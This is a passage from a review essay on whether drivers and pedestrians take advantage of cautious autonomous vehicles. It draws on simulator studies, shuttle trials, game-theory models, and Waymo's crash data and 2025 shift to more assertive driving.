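Researchers have studied following distance more often than cut-ins. In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) cite an analysis of Waymo recordings in which people drove 2.23 seconds behind AVs and 2.38 seconds behind human-driven cars. Their own simulator experiment also found that people followed AVs more closely. But the 2025 paper by Reddy, Raju and colleagues cites another analysis of Waymo's data in which people left more room behind AVs than behind human-driven cars.

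Drivers' opinions of AVs may also matter. In a Chinese field test with ten drivers, those who believed in the technology followed a recognisable AV more closely, while sceptics left more room. When the AV looked like an ordinary car, following distances did not change.

Average following distances can also be shorter without any change in how people drive. In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that three other factors contributed to the shorter distances behind AVs in Lyft's recordings: AVs and human-driven cars led traffic under different conditions, AVs drove more steadily, and AVs had other distinctive driving characteristics.

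In the simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), drivers spent less time at very short following distances when there were more automated trucks on the road. This was because they followed trucks more often, and people leave more room behind a truck. They did not become more cautious behind either cars or trucks.

Even if people follow AVs more closely, this is weak evidence that they are taking advantage of the AVs' caution. An AV does not have to give way to the car behind it, and the driver of that car gains almost nothing by sitting a few metres closer. The driver may just expect the AV to brake smoothly.

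### Crashes from behind

Crash reports can seem to show that AVs have a particular problem with the drivers behind them. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) reports that another vehicle hit the AV from behind in 73 per cent of California crashes involving AVs in autonomous mode. Rear-end collisions make up 33 per cent of all US crashes, according to Goodall's poster on the work. Human drivers should be hit from behind in an even smaller share of their crashes, because a driver in a rear-end crash may be the one who hit the car ahead.

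But crashes from behind can make up a high share of AVs' crashes without happening more often than they do to human-driven cars. If an AV rarely causes crashes, other drivers will cause most of the crashes it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other vehicles hit both AVs and human-driven cars from behind once per million miles. If human drivers have three other crashes in that distance and AVs have 0.37, crashes from behind make up 25 per cent of the total for human drivers and 73 per cent for AVs. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also makes the general point that the mix of crash types cannot show whether AVs crash more or less often than people.

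Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that driverless Waymos had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Other vehicles also hit them from behind 40 per cent less often per mile. Because this reduction is smaller than the overall one, being hit from behind would still make up almost twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes.

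*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The 40 per cent figure is uncertain because there were so few crashes, but it gives no sign that other drivers hit Waymo's cars unusually often.

Rear-end crashes are weak evidence about whether drivers exploit AVs, because exploiting an AV requires predicting it well, and a driver who hits one has usually misjudged it and gains nothing. The 2026 paper by Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah cites an analysis in which the most common crash between an AV and a human-driven car involved a stationary AV and a car approaching from behind. The explanation given was that the AV had braked suddenly and the driver behind had not reacted in time.

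### Exploitation or accurate learning?

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for shorter gaps. One is deliberate exploitation, where drivers take space because they know the AV will yield. The other, which they call implicit recalibration, is that drivers learn that the AV brakes reliably and judge, perhaps correctly, that a shorter gap is safe. Both can be true, even of the same driver.

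A human driver might not make room for a car cutting in because they have not noticed it or do not want to give up the space. An AV is more likely to notice the car and to give way. Drivers who cut in more readily because they expect the AV to notice them have adjusted their judgment of the risk, while those who do so because they expect it to give way are exploiting it.

Accurate learning could easily account for the 2-metre difference in the Waymo data. A car at 45 km/h covers 2 metres in 0.16 seconds, so a driver who expects the AV to react that much sooner than a person can leave a gap 2 metres shorter without making it brake any harder. This does not show that drivers think this way, but the difference is small enough to explain without a motive such as aggression.

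Some drivers seem willing to take advantage of cautious AVs. Reddy, Raju and colleagues cite a study in which people watched traffic videos and said what they would do. Those with aggressive or moderate driving styles were more likely to take advantage of AVs, while defensive drivers treated AVs and human drivers alike. These answers indicate willingness, but they cannot show how often drivers act on it.

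An experiment could separate the two explanations by using AVs that brake equally well in an emergency but differ in how readily they yield. Some would make room for every cut-in, and others would close the gap early, while it was still safe. Drivers would first need to see that both kinds brake reliably. If they then took smaller gaps only ahead of the AVs that made room, willingness to yield would explain the difference. If they took equally small gaps ahead of both, reliable braking would be the better explanation.

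The simulator study of assertive and defensive AVs came close to this test. The researchers could not vary how hard the AVs braked, but people still left more room ahead of AVs that followed closely, which suggests they were responding to how assertive the AVs seemed. But an AV that follows closely may also look less able to stop, so the result fits both explanations.

Recordings could also help if they included the gaps drivers refused and how hard the car behind had to brake. Drivers who exploit AVs might make them brake harder than they make human drivers brake, while drivers who have only learned that AVs react faster should not. In the Waymo data, the AV slowed by a median of 2.42 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, compared with 1.42 km/h for human drivers. But the AV also tends to keep a longer following distance, so it may have slowed to restore that distance, not because the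 driver forced it to.

If drivers have learned to judge AVs correctly, cut-ins ahead of AVs should lead to near misses no more often than cut-ins ahead of human drivers. A higher rate would mean that drivers expect too much of the AV's braking, whether or not they intend to exploit it. Tracking the same drivers over months would also show whether they leave smaller gaps as they see AVs brake, and larger ones again after an AV brakes late.

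Whether drivers are exploiting AVs affects how an AV should respond. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that AVs keep at least 2 metres of extra room when cars are alongside. This adds a margin of safety with little downside if drivers have accurately learned how well AVs brake, but it gives drivers more space to take if they are exploiting AVs.

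## Do pedestrians take advantage of cautious autonomous vehicles?

A driver who misjudges an AV while cutting in ahead of it will probably damage a car, but a pedestrian who makes the same mistake may die. Pedestrians therefore need to be much surer than drivers do that an AV will stop before they take advantage of it. Adam Millard-Ball has argued that pedestrians will be sure enough.

### Why pedestrians wait

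*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models street crossings as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. Millard-Ball summarised the argument in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), when the paper first appeared online. He observes that on most streets today, pedestrians give way to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop.

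Suppose that going first saves the pedestrian b seconds, that a collision is as bad as losing C seconds, and that the car fails to stop with probability q. Stepping out is worthwhile if

(1 − q)b > qC

Suppose a pedestrian gains 10 seconds by stepping out (b), and being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds (C). Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the probability that the vehicle fails to stop (q) is below about 1 in 100,000. A pedestrian who thinks that one driver in 1,000 would fail to stop expects to lose about 1,000 seconds by stepping out, and waits. If an AV fails to stop only once in ten million times, the expected loss is a tenth of a second, and the pedestrian goes. The pedestrian's vulnerability affects the decision only through the expected loss, qC, which approaches zero as q does. Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians will be able to cross "with impunity".

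He adds the condition that the AV must have enough room to brake. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a tyre friction coefficient of 0.7, an AV travelling at 40 km/h needs about 11 metres to stop. Even with a cautious policy, it will hit someone who steps out closer than that and stays in its path.

De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022), who studied automated shuttles in Oslo, dispute the use of chicken as the model. In *Interact or counteract?*, they argue that road users would rather let the other go first than have both wait, whereas chicken assumes the opposite. Game theorists call their version a Leader game. It swaps two numbers in the first section's payoff matrix, so that a pedestrian who waits gets 1 if the car goes and 0 if the car waits too.

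The change makes giving way less bad, but it does not protect a cautious AV, because going is still the pedestrian's best reply to a car that is certain to yield. The pedestrian should now go if the chance that the car goes is below 2/103, or about 2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in chicken.

### What the argument predicts for cities

Millard-Ball imagines a 2050 in which AVs are the norm. Pedestrians in dense city centres cross wherever they like, cyclists ride in the middle of the lane and children play basketball on residential streets. AVs become so slow that people walk or cycle instead. The AVs might also obstruct one another, because each could predict that the other would brake and so cut in.

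Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three possible outcomes. In one, pedestrians dominate city centres and cars drop their passengers at the edge. In another, governments protect traffic speeds with fences, fines and rules that make pedestrians liable for collisions. In the third, people keep driving themselves because other road users still give way to human drivers.

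These predictions hold only if AVs stop whenever they physically can and pedestrians know it. AVs must also make up most of the traffic, or a pedestrian who steps out in front of one may meet a human driver in the next lane. And pedestrians must care more about saving a few seconds than about being considerate or avoiding an unpleasant encounter.

### Cars with a hidden driver

Before driverless cars were common, researchers could study reactions to them by hiding the driver. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by design researcher Wendy Ju's group at Stanford University. The driver of a Volkswagen wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat and steered by the bottom of the wheel. The car had fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". Of 30 people interviewed afterwards, 26 thought the car was driving itself.

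The researchers filmed 67 encounters, 49 at a pedestrian crossing by a car park exit and 18 at a roundabout popular with cyclists. Most people behaved normally. Only two clearly avoided walking in front of the car and went around it, both on a day when the driver deliberately approached faster, stopped later and briefly started forward again. One pedestrian said the same behaviour from a human driver would have annoyed them more.

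This is evidence that people can cross without making eye contact with a driver, but it is weak evidence about whether they exploit cautious cars. Pedestrians had priority at the crossing, so walking in front of the car was not taking advantage of it. The researchers also did not test the same car with a visible driver for comparison. Many people on the campus were interested in technology, and some stopped to take photographs, so pedestrians might behave differently once driverless cars become ordinary.

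Later hidden-driver studies did record deliberate obstruction. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) reports ten incidents, ranging from playful to aggressive, from five studies over four years in three countries. It calls the behaviour "griefing", an online gaming term for deliberately spoiling the game for other players.

The ten incidents show that some people obstruct AVs on purpose, but not how often. The published summary does not give the total number of encounters in the five studies, so the rate could be 2 per cent (ten in 500) or 0.1 per cent (ten in 10,000). A count that grows over four years does not show that the behaviour is becoming more common, because the number of encounters grows too.

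### Shuttles on public streets

Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, analysed 22 hours of video from trials of low-speed shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. They counted an interaction whenever someone entered the shuttle's path within about 5 metres of it, or changed course or stopped because of it.

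Of 516 classified interactions, 225 involved someone passing alongside the shuttle and 186 involved someone crossing ahead of it. People changed course in 63 and stopped to let the shuttle go in 37. Only five involved someone "testing" the shuttle, by stepping into its path or waiting until the last moment to step out.

The figure of five may leave out people who took priority less obviously. In Trikala, the shuttle had priority at every junction, yet people crossed ahead of it 46 times. Some may have relied on it to brake, while others may have had plenty of time to cross. The classification also left out unusual cases, including parked cars blocking the route.

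Some pedestrians also gave up priority. At zebra crossings in Trikala, where pedestrians should have had priority, 22 people crossed ahead of the shuttle and nine stopped for it. If pedestrians had concluded that a driverless vehicle always stops, they would have had the least reason to wait at these crossings.

De Ceunynck and colleagues observed two shuttles in Oslo from May to November 2019, at five points along a 1.2-kilometre route. Among several thousand interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders, they recorded 21 cases of behaviour they called ignorant or aggressive. Some pedestrians deliberately stepped in front of a shuttle, and some cyclists rode straight at one and swerved late. The operator also described a cyclist who rode close to the shuttle almost every day to make it stop, but this happened outside the filmed periods.

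In about 200 encounters where a pedestrian and a shuttle met head-on in shared space, more than 90 per cent of the pedestrians moved aside. The shuttle still slowed or stopped in about 40 per cent of these encounters, because many pedestrians reacted slowly. An operator who counted only the delays could easily mistake these slow reactions for pedestrians taking advantage of the shuttle.

The Oslo trial was a poor test of Millard-Ball's prediction, however, because the shuttles were not reliably cautious. They failed to yield in 26 per cent of 78 interactions at one set of pedestrian crossings and in 50 per cent of 32 at another. The rates for ordinary drivers at the same places, 31 and 50 per cent of sampled interactions, were not significantly different, so a pedestrian who watched the shuttles closely would have had no reason to trust them more than a human driver.

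### Do people accept smaller gaps?

Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, set out to test the prediction directly in London. Before driverless pods began running in Greenwich, she asked 267 people who lived or worked there to rate the risks of traffic. They thought pedestrians would face about the same risk around AVs as around human-driven vehicles. Observers then recorded 66 people crossing near an approaching pod and 264 passing or being passed by one.

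Of the 66 people crossing, 48 per cent went in front of the pod, 41 per cent went behind it and 11 per cent waited. Hulse compares the 89 per cent who did not wait with 60 to 65 per cent in earlier studies of human-driven vehicles. About half of those who went in front crossed when the pod was no more than 10 metres away. At 4.17 metres per second, the pod would cover that distance in 2.4 seconds. In ordinary traffic, pedestrians rarely accept gaps below 2 seconds and more often accept gaps of at least 3.

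These figures fit the prediction better than anything in the shuttle videos, but the comparison with earlier studies is rough. The pods moved at about 9 miles per hour through a space designed for pedestrians and cyclists, while the earlier studies mostly covered conventional traffic elsewhere. People may have felt safe because the pod was slow, whether or not it had a driver. About a fifth of those who crossed in front were inattentive and may not have decided to accept the gap at all.

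People were more cautious when a pod came towards them along the shared path. Ninety-five per cent moved aside when it approached head-on, and 73 per cent did when it came from behind. One man deliberately stayed in front of a pod and made it follow him slowly before letting it through. Another put his face so close to the window that the pod stopped.

Hulse concludes that, contrary to the prediction, people did not take more risks. Her results on passing support this, but her results on crossing are inconclusive. To settle the question, she would have needed to observe a human-driven pod moving at the same speed on the same path.

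The field studies with a known number of encounters give these rates of deliberate testing or obstruction:

| Study | Encounters | Deliberate cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothenbücher and colleagues | 67 | None reported | 0% |
| Madigan and colleagues | 516 | 5 | 1% |
| De Ceunynck and colleagues | Several thousand | 21 | Under 1% |
| Hulse | 330 | 2 | 0.6% |

The studies differ in what they count as an encounter and as deliberate obstruction, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Observing no cases in 67 encounters is also compatible with a true rate of about 4 per cent. Still, deliberate obstruction was rare in every study, although the vehicles were slow enough to make it fairly safe.

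*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) compares AVs with human-driven vehicles in the same recordings. Pu, Xie and colleagues extracted near misses from a dataset covering six US cities and trained separate simulated pedestrians for the two types of vehicle. The simulated pedestrians reacted faster to AVs and yielded to them more often.

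That result suggests that pedestrians don't exploit AVs, but the yielding rates come from simulations, not observations of real pedestrians. The sample of near misses also probably leaves out the behaviour that Millard-Ball predicted. A pedestrian who successfully exploits an AV steps out early enough for it to brake comfortably, without a near miss.

### What people learn with experience

If the prediction is right, exploitation should increase with experience, because a pedestrian meeting an AV for the first time does not know its policy. De Ceunynck and colleagues found very little change over their months of filming. As part of the same project, Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023) surveyed pedestrians and cyclists in Oslo and Kongsberg for *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?* Both groups tended to give way to the shuttles, but cyclists in Oslo became less considerate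 over time.

Cyclists had more to gain than pedestrians, because they were often faster than the shuttle and got stuck behind it. Experience can also make people more cautious. De Ceunynck and colleagues cite a study of one of the Oslo junctions a year later, when the shuttles yielded to cyclists more often. In several encounters the cyclist and the shuttle both stopped for each other, perhaps because cyclists remembered that the shuttles had cut in front of them.

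People in US cities with driverless cars have had more chance to learn. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker, Lee and colleagues interviewed residents about how they and others behave around these cars. The most common responses included being more cautious, letting the AV pass, and waving or staring at it. Interviewees also described people cutting AVs off, slowing them down and crossing recklessly in front of them.

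The interviews show that caution and exploitation both occur in the same cities, but not how often. People remember reckless crossings more easily than ordinary ones, so the number of people who mention a behaviour does not measure how often it occurs.

### Do robotaxis always stop?

Robotaxis are a better test than shuttles because they travel at normal city speeds and often have no employee on board. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that Waymo estimates, from data through 2025, that its vehicles have 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities.

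But a car can avoid hitting pedestrians without always giving way to them. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a test by the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen occasions when a Waymo drove past instead of stopping as he tried to use a marked crossing near his home in San Francisco. If a car's planner correctly predicts that someone at the kerb will keep waiting, the car can drive past every time without a collision. Pedestrians who see this will learn that the car avoids hitting people, but not that it always lets them go first.

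An autonomous vehicle may also fail to stop in time. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the street away from a junction in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. One collision is weak evidence of the overall rate, but it gives parents who read about it a reason to teach their children not to rely on the car to stop.

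There appears to be no published count from 2025 or 2026 of how often people step in front of robotaxis or block them. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that people in Phoenix are already learning to exploit robotaxis. It gives no figures, but as an illustration it describes a man who strolls across the street against the signal because he knows the Waymo will stop.

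Videos of people deliberately obstructing autonomous vehicles can be common even if the behaviour is rare. Lorinc reports in *Western City* that Waymo was providing almost 300,000 trips a week in California by March 2026. If people obstructed just one trip in 1,000, there would be about 300 incidents a week.

### Saving time, testing the car and attacking it

"Bullying" covers behaviour with different motives. Someone who crosses ahead of an AV to save ten seconds only wants it to brake. Crossing signals, shorter waits for pedestrians or a more assertive driving policy could change that choice. If the pedestrian already has the right of way, there is nothing to correct, because the law requires the AV to give way.

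People who test an AV want to see what it does and may lose time doing it, so a shorter wait at the crossing would not stop them. Their curiosity may fade as AVs become familiar, although Moore and colleagues caution that nobody knows how long this will take. A dramatic response from the AV, such as a loud alarm, could make testing it more entertaining.

Attacks on robotaxis have little to do with priority at a crossing. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes how two people attacked a Waymo in San Francisco one night in May 2026 and shattered the windscreen in front of a passenger. For about ten minutes, the passenger could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. In 2025, prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism after four incidents involving Waymos.

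A cautious policy makes it easier for attackers to trap an AV and its passenger. A human driver might edge forward or reverse to escape, but an AV that never moves towards a person cannot leave if one attacker stands in front and another behind. Making the AV more assertive at crossings would not solve this. The passenger needs a working horn and a quick connection to someone who can help and can safely move the car.

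Barmann reports that San Francisco police classified the May attack as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the car's video unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Waymo had also refused to give the passenger the video. The company could therefore treat the attack as property damage and choose not to pursue it, although the passenger had feared for his life.

### How far has the prediction come true?

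Pedestrians have not taken over the streets in cities with AVs, but Millard-Ball's prediction was about cities where AVs dominate the traffic. Lorinc reports that Waymo accounts for about a tenth of San Francisco's ride-hailing market, and ride-hailing is only part of the traffic. Someone who steps into the road there still has to watch for human drivers, and robotaxis do not always yield. So the evidence so far cannot refute the prediction for a city where every car reliably stops.

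Most people in the shuttle and pod trials made room for the vehicle, even when it was slow and looked unlikely to hurt them. This counts against the claim that people will exploit AVs as soon as they meet them. The few deliberate tests, the cyclists in Oslo and the accounts from US residents show that some people do take advantage. Nobody has yet shown that pedestrians in general step out more often in front of an AV than in front of a similar human-driven car.

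The government crackdown on jaywalking that Millard-Ball considered possible has not happened either. Changing Lanes notes that Virginia, Denver, California and New York City decriminalised jaywalking between 2020 and 2024, mainly to limit police discretion. The threat of a fine is therefore weaker in some of the places where AVs operate, so the main reason for pedestrians to wait there is the risk of injury.

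A direct test would compare how often pedestrians without the right of way step out in front of AVs and human-driven cars at the same crossings, when the vehicles approach at similar speeds and distances. If 5 per cent stepped out in front of human drivers and 7 per cent in front of AVs, researchers would need about 2,200 encounters with each type of vehicle to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to repeat the comparison as AVs became more common, because a pedestrian who meets one AV a month has little opportunity to learn that it will stop.

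## What happens when an autonomous vehicle drives assertively?

A company that thinks its AVs give way too often can program an assertive policy, in which the car takes space or priority and relies on others to adjust. In a driving simulator, researchers can test how this affects other drivers by changing only the AV's behaviour. Waymo made its robotaxis more assertive in 2025, and its crash record gives a rough idea of whether they became more dangerous.

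### Three cars at the same junction

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, had 50 New York drivers meet AVs at virtual junctions with yield signs on both roads. Each driver had 12 encounters and knew that the other cars were AVs. The AV matched the driver's speed on the approach so that both would arrive at about the same time. It then did one of three things:

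- The yielding car slowed down, kept rolling slowly until it reached the junction, and then drove through.
- The unyielding car drove through without giving way.
- The responsive car had a contingent policy, meaning that it went or yielded depending on how the driver behaved. A neural network trained on encounters between human drivers made the decision.

The cars looked identical and came in random order. After each encounter, drivers rated their own hesitation, stress and relaxation on five-point scales. The table compares the average ratings with those for the responsive car.

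| | Yielding car | Unyielding car |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | 0.39 higher | No significant difference |
| Stress | 0.49 higher | 0.78 higher |
| Relaxation | 0.55 lower | 0.90 lower |

Drivers found the unyielding car the most stressful, and 20 of them called it aggressive. But they were less hesitant with it than with the yielding car. One driver said the unyielding car's firm decision to go made it easy to know they should yield. Another driver could not tell whether to go when facing the yielding car, and waited until it went. Yang and colleagues conclude that hesitation depends mainly on how clear the AV's intentions are.

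However, the yielding car was a poor example of a cautious policy because it crept forward instead of stopping. One driver described it as "pushy aggressive", like someone who inches ahead to hurry others along. A car that stopped well short of the junction might have caused less hesitation. Still, one participant said the yielding car was like the Waymos in San Francisco, where driver and car had sometimes waited for each other for up to 30 seconds.

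The responsive car also differed from the others in two ways whose effects the experiment cannot separate. It reacted to the driver, and it drove in a more familiar way because it had learned its reactions from people. Familiarity alone was not enough to put people at ease, though. When the researchers asked drivers who strongly disliked the unyielding car whether they recognised such driving, all but two said they did.

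### Who gained from each policy?

In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the recordings and counted how often the human went first. The table gives the totals.

| | Yielding car | Responsive car | Unyielding car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human had right of way | 61 of 75 | 52 of 75 | 4 of 74 |
| AV had right of way | 54 of 75 | 34 of 75 | 3 of 71 |
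| Right of way ambiguous | 36 of 49 | 30 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

The unyielding car nearly always went first while the human waited, which is the outcome a leader gets in the game of chicken. It did so even when the human had right of way, so it was breaking the rules as well as being assertive. An AV could instead be assertive only when it has right of way, but the experiment did not include such a car.

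People went first in 76 per cent of all trials with the yielding car and 58 per cent with the responsive one. Yet they were more relaxed with the responsive car, so going first more often did not make up for the uncertainty. The yielding car gave up its turn more often and still left drivers more stressed. (At the junction with ambiguous right of way, the difference between 36 of 49 and 30 of 50 could easily be chance.)

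With the responsive car, the order in which the cars went partly followed the US rule that the car on the right has priority when two arrive together. When both cars were going straight, the human went first in 19 of 25 trials if they came from the right, and in 7 of 25 if the AV did. When the car on the right was turning left and the other was going straight, the human went first in 17 of 25 trials, whether they were turning or going straight. Most participants believed that a car going straight has priority over one turning left, and only four of the 50 mentioned the priority of the car on the right. The legal rule and the popular belief may have cancelled each other out, though 25 trials per group is too few to be sure.

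Broaddus and colleagues also fitted response maps, which predict a driver's acceleration from the recent positions of both cars. In one layout, when the AV went first, drivers braked near the yielding and responsive cars but accelerated after the unyielding one, because it cleared the junction quickly. However, each map covers only trials with the same outcome. The people who let the yielding car go first were a minority and may have been more hesitant already, so differences between the maps may not come only from the AV's behaviour.

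The ratings leave out the encounters where an assertive AV would be most dangerous. Yang and colleagues excluded 56 of the 600 trials because the driver did not report noticing the other car. These included 18 of the 200 trials with the unyielding car, or 9 per cent. Some drivers may have seen it and forgotten, and missing it would not always lead to a crash. But if a crash is a million times as bad as going first is good, an AV should commit to going first only when the chance that a human fails to yield is below about one in a million.

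A simulator also can't show what people do when a mistake could injure them. These drivers couldn't learn each car's policy either, because the cars looked the same and drivers met each type only once per layout. On a real road, a driver who recognised a car that never yields might find it less stressful, or might try to force it to stop.

### What drivers mean by "aggressive"

The unyielding car ignored the other driver, whereas the Stackelberg planner by Sadigh and colleagues predicts how the driver will respond and plans accordingly. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) tested a version of that planner on 20 people in a virtual reality motorway merge. Participants came in pairs and believed that their partner was always driving the other car, but in half the trials it was an AV. Each car had its own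 colour so that participants could describe any differences afterwards.

There were 11 collisions with the AV and three between human drivers. The researchers give rates of about 3 and 1 per cent and conclude that the AV did not significantly increase the risk, because the difference was not statistically significant. With so few collisions, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase. The researchers left the collisions out of the rest of their analysis, so the other results describe only merges without a collision.

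Even in those merges, drivers spent more time looking at the AV than at a human-driven car. Drivers joining from the slip road also felt less safe with the AV. The headsets showed no mirrors, so checking on the other car took more effort than usual, but this was true for both the AV and the human-driven car.

Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that some cars behaved differently. One called the AVs "aggressive, reckless", while others complained about abrupt changes of speed or said the AV seemed unable to decide whether to accelerate or stop. As with the creeping car in New York, people may call a car aggressive because they cannot tell what it is about to do, so they might not make the same complaint about an AV that takes its turn promptly and clearly. The planner's behaviour also depended on its settings, which Scarì and colleagues had to retune for their simulator.

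People responded to the differences in opposite ways. Five of the 13 said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to merge ahead, while seven became more cautious. An AV that seems aggressive can therefore lead one driver to yield and another to speed up to get ahead. If its planner models every driver as yielding, it will mispredict the second driver.

### Waymo's change of driving style

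According to WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), an NPR interview with Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley, early Waymos always let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop together. By late 2025, a Waymo that arrived first was more likely to take its turn. Waymo calls the new style "confidently assertive".

Reports of the change had begun by June. SFist (2025) describes Waymos that started rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Human drivers often do this, though it is technically against the rules. Bindley also reported that Waymos had changed lanes without signalling, and that police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Waymo told her that it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and had not intentionally made them bend those rules.

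Waymo gives several reasons for the change. David Margines, its director of product management, said that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what other people expect. The company also wanted passengers to arrive sooner. A senior product manager told Bindley that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic.

The New York experiment partly supports the argument about predictability, since the unyielding car caused less hesitation than the yielding one. But the argument applies better to some of the new behaviours than to others. A Waymo that takes its turn at a four-way stop does what other drivers expect, while one that changes lanes without signalling is harder to predict. A rolling start at a crosswalk is predictable but leaves less room to stop if the pedestrian turns back.

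Waymos can still hesitate despite their more assertive style. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), a reader describes Waymos that freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams.

### Crash rates before and after

Margines said that the more human style had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data. Waymo does publish its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. According to its latest figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 estimated for human drivers.

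Waymo published earlier results after 56.7 million miles. EVMagz reports that the total had reached 96 million by June 2025, so Waymo probably collected most of the earlier data before the change in driving style. The table shows the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers at three points, including Waymo's published figures up to December 2025.

| Type of injury crash | First 56.7 million miles | 170.7 million miles, to December 2025 | 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 |
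|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Cyclist | 82% | 85% | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 82% | 81% | 82% |
| Vehicles at a junction | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Each column includes the miles in the columns before it, which makes recent changes harder to see. But Waymo's cars drove about two-thirds of the 271.3 million miles after June 2025, so a large increase in these crashes should have shown up.

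Subtracting the December totals from the June totals gives about 60 injury crashes in the first half of 2026, or 0.60 per million miles, compared with 0.71 for the period through December. Chance could explain the difference, and the newer figures include Atlanta for the first time.

These figures are evidence against a large overall rise in crashes, but they do not isolate the effect of assertiveness. Waymo changed other parts of its software and expanded its service over the same period, so better perception, for example, could have hidden harm from more assertive driving. No published data link assertiveness itself to more or fewer crashes.

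Other studies do not fill the gap. The independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) uses data from 2021 to 2024, before the change. It found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, one of the four cities.

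Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, after the change, and judged that the company probably could not have prevented most of them. This is evidence that assertive driving does not often cause serious crashes. The review does not show whether a less assertive car would have had the same crashes, because a car that waits at a junction is in a different place a few seconds later.

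Raw crash counts are even less informative. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. The results may also not apply elsewhere, since analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

Waymo could isolate the effect of assertiveness by randomly assigning two versions of its software, identical except for assertiveness, to cars in the same city. But injury crashes would be too rare to compare. If the more assertive version had 20 per cent more injury crashes, each version would have to drive about 650 million miles for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Waymo would need to measure a more frequent event, such as hard braking by other drivers.

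### School buses and close calls

In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that had let its cars pass stopped school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Texas officials documented at least 19 illegal passes that school year, some while students were getting on or off. *Waymo responds to safety concerns amid investigation* (McCarthy, 2025) reports that one Texas school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students were arriving or leaving. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported in April that Waymos in Austin and Atlanta were still passing school buses.

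An assertive style could explain why the cars drove on too early, as an impatient human driver might, but the software could equally have misread the bus's signals or applied the wrong rule. Nothing published connects the fault to the change in style. The AV safety researcher Phil Koopman told Streetsblog NYC that a big change to software can bring new problems, but that would apply to any large update. The November 2026 recalls concerned closed lanes and hand signals, and they do not establish a link either.

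A 2026 CNN investigation collected hundreds of incidents from government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that San Francisco residents described close calls with pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren and people in wheelchairs. Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

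Waymo may be right about the fraction, but close calls still endanger people, and crash rates do not include them. The collection does not compare rates before and after the change, so it can't show whether close calls became more common. Many of the incidents, such as driving into floodwater or stalling during a power cut, also had little to do with assertiveness.

### Who bears the cost when others have to brake?

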